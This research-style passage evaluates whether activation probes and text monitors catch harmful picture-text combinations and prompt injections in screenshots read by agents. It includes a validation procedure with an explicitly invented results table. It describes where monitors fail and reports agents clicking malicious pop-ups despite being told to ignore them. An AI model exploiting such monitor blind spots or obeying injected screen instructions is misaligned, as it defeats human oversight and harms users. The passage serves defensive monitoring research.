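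The information is thus available to a probe, but the model may not have combined it. A probe can add one point for a hazardous scene and one for an action request. The unsafe case has both, so it scores 2, while the other three score 0 or 1. A probe on separate encodings of the picture and the text reached 93.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so most of the result doesn't require the model to connect them. That may not matter for a monitor. Poor transfer between benchmarks is a larger problem, since probes trained on one benchmark scored only 0.48 to 0.67 on another.

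Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, tested a probe on Qwen3.5-9B that was meant to detect harm arising from a picture and text together. The probe kept 88% accuracy on held-out groups of examples but hardly used the picture. The average probability it gave to such harm was 0.81 with the picture and 0.82 without it. They also found no reliable way to suppress the signal in this model without disturbing harmless inputs. A signal that a probe can read may therefore be useless for steering, and directions that work for steering may also be hard to read.

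*HiddenDetect* (2025) reports that comparing a VLM's activations with a refusal vector detects harmful requests in both text and pictures. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tests with pictures used FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as text in pictures, and MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is plainly visible. These tests don't show whether the method would detect a hazard that depends on both the scene and the request.

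### A validation procedure

To find out whether a text monitor works on pictures, the company can test the same content in three forms:

1. Collect harmful requests and a harmless counterpart on the same subject for each. Present each one as typed text with a blank picture, as the same words inside a screenshot, and as a natural picture. Use one neutral question for the last two forms, and have people check that all three convey the same request.
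2. Divide the examples into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all versions of a request, and all uses of a picture, in the same set.
3. On the harmless calibration examples, find the threshold at which the monitor flags 5%. Do this first for typed text and then separately for each of the other forms.
4. On the test set, measure false alarms and recall (the share of harmful examples that the monitor flags) for each form, with the text threshold and with the form's own.

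The results below are invented and assume 200 harmful and 200 harmless test examples per form:

| Form | False alarms, text threshold | Recall, text threshold | Recall, own threshold (5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 10 (5%) | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Text in a screenshot | 16 (8%) | 144 (72%) | 132 (66%) |
| Natural picture | 120 (60%) | 136 (68%) | 24 (12%) |

With the threshold set on text, the monitor seems to detect harmful natural pictures almost as well as harmful screenshots, but it also flags 60% of the harmless pictures. With a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless pictures, it catches 12% of the harmful ones, compared with 5% for random flagging. If it had caught 80%, a new threshold would have been enough. Re-centring won't help either, because the monitor is poor at ranking harmful pictures above harmless ones. For screenshots, the company could compare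 the monitor with a text filter that reads the words on the screen.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step is too high for an agent, though it is convenient for a study. If false alarms were independent, a 100-step task would have a 99% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step, or one in 2,000. The company would need many thousands of harmless steps to measure a rate that low.

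Earlier work has used parts of this procedure. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared refusal across eight picture conditions, three of which included text in different styles. *Text2VLM* (2025) describes how to turn text safety datasets into multimodal prompts, and found that models refused fewer harmful requests in that form. Both studies measured model behavior, so the monitor's recall still has to be tested separately.

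### Agents that read screens

Published tests of activation monitors on screen-reading agents are rare. The clearest is a small June 2026 experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added a banner with malicious instructions to one screenshot in each. A linear probe distinguished these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

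They then kept the banner's position, font and colour but changed its content:

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe had mainly learned to detect a banner with text on it. It ranked malicious instructions somewhat above harmless ones, but the test included only five harmless instructions and 20 tasks. A probe trained only on text injections, in either page code or tool output, scored 0.512 on screenshots, no better than guessing.

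The text probes were poor detectors even on text, so that last result isn't clear evidence that text monitors fail on screens. They scored 0.71 and 0.77 on text, where a classifier could reach 1.00 from a few facts such as how much longer the injection had made the prompt. The probes also tended to score harmless added text above malicious text. A fair test of transfer would start with a probe that passes such controls on text. The experiment replayed recorded actions, and the model rarely produced a valid action of its own, so the results can't show whether an alarm would have prevented any harm.

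An alarm should also respond to what the agent is about to do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), which studies text agents, found that monitors trained on constructed contrasting examples tend to recognise the situation instead of the action. One direction it cites separated its constructed examples perfectly but detected none of 143 contexts in which the model went on to act unsafely. Probes trained on whether the agent committed to the action did better, scoring 0.85. The same distinction matters for robots, because a policy that repeats movements tied to fixed positions can cause harm even when nothing suspicious is in view.

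*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that text filters miss instructions inside screenshots and that agents can't take back a sent message. It describes tests in which agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in most trials, even when they were prompted to ignore pop-ups. *SeerGuard* (2026) monitors phone agents by predicting what the next screen will look like and judging whether the result would be unsafe. It doesn't use the agent's activations.

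### When the error is in what the model sees

Many overseers also read an agent's written reasoning. This works best when the agent correctly describes a bad plan. But suppose an agent misreads a "Delete" button as "Download" and writes that it will click the button to save the report. The written reasoning is sensible and harmless, so a monitor that reads only text has no reason to flag it.

For a rough idea of how often this matters, Xiao and colleagues inspected 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B to risky combinations of picture and request. In 37%, the response seemed to overlook the risk in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky element but missed why it was dangerous, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving tips on swapping its parts. A monitoring model that read only the text could catch many of the responses that mentioned the risky element,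 but would have little evidence for catching those that overlooked it. The responses inspected were final answers, and longer reasoning might mention more of what is in the picture.

They suggest that the model pays too little attention to the risk in the picture. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention to the picture. These percentages aren't comparable, because each depends on how many harmful tokens there are. If 3% of a picture's tokens show the hazard, they would receive about 3% of the attention even if the model attended to every part of the picture equally.

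Having another model describe the picture helps only if the description includes the dangerous detail. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), replacing pictures with captions made only one of three VLMs safer, by less than five points, because captions often left out small visual details. Activations could help, since Veikherman and colleagues' study of visual errors found that image tokens usually contained the correct attribute even when the answer was wrong. But if the vision encoder confuses "Delete" with "Download", a probe on later layers may make the same mistake. A second model with a different encoder, given the original screenshot, would be a more independent check.

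An agent's refusal to act doesn't necessarily mean it detected that its visual evidence was inadequate. Suresh and colleagues asked VLMs questions that the picture couldn't answer. Refusals by InternVL3-2B rose by 27 points when it was told to refuse if the picture lacked evidence, and by 41 points when it was told simply to refuse questions that should not be answered. An overseer who counts refusals would prefer the second instruction, although it doesn't require the model to check the evidence.

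### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about how much effort to devote to interpretability for images and video. Some consider it essential because the most capable models already process images, so safety methods that cover only text leave part of the input unexamined. Tools and expertise also take years to build, and research on text is already far ahead.

The opposing view is that interpretability hasn't yet proved useful for safety on text, so extending it to other inputs doesn't address the main obstacle. If a method solved the problem for text, there would be little reason to expect it to fail on images, and a few checks could confirm that it works. People who hold this view can still support some work on images to diversify research.

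A third argument is that studying images may be an easier way to make discoveries that later help with text. Image generators can do impressive things with far fewer parameters than language models, and for some image tasks researchers can construct inputs whose ideal output they know. Images also don't come divided into words, so researchers are less likely to assume that a model's concepts match familiar ones.

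The evidence on monitors gives each of the first two views some support. The refusal direction from text needed only a new zero point to work on harmful pictures, the kind of small adjustment the text-first view predicts. The probes trained on injections in text couldn't even tell malicious text from harmless text, so their failure on screenshots may have nothing to do with pictures. But hazards that depend on both a scene and a request have no text-only equivalent, and probes for them transferred poorly even from one set of pictures to another. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) likewise found that VLMs recognise what is in the picture and the caption but often fail to connect the two. Better text monitors alone are unlikely to fix that failure.
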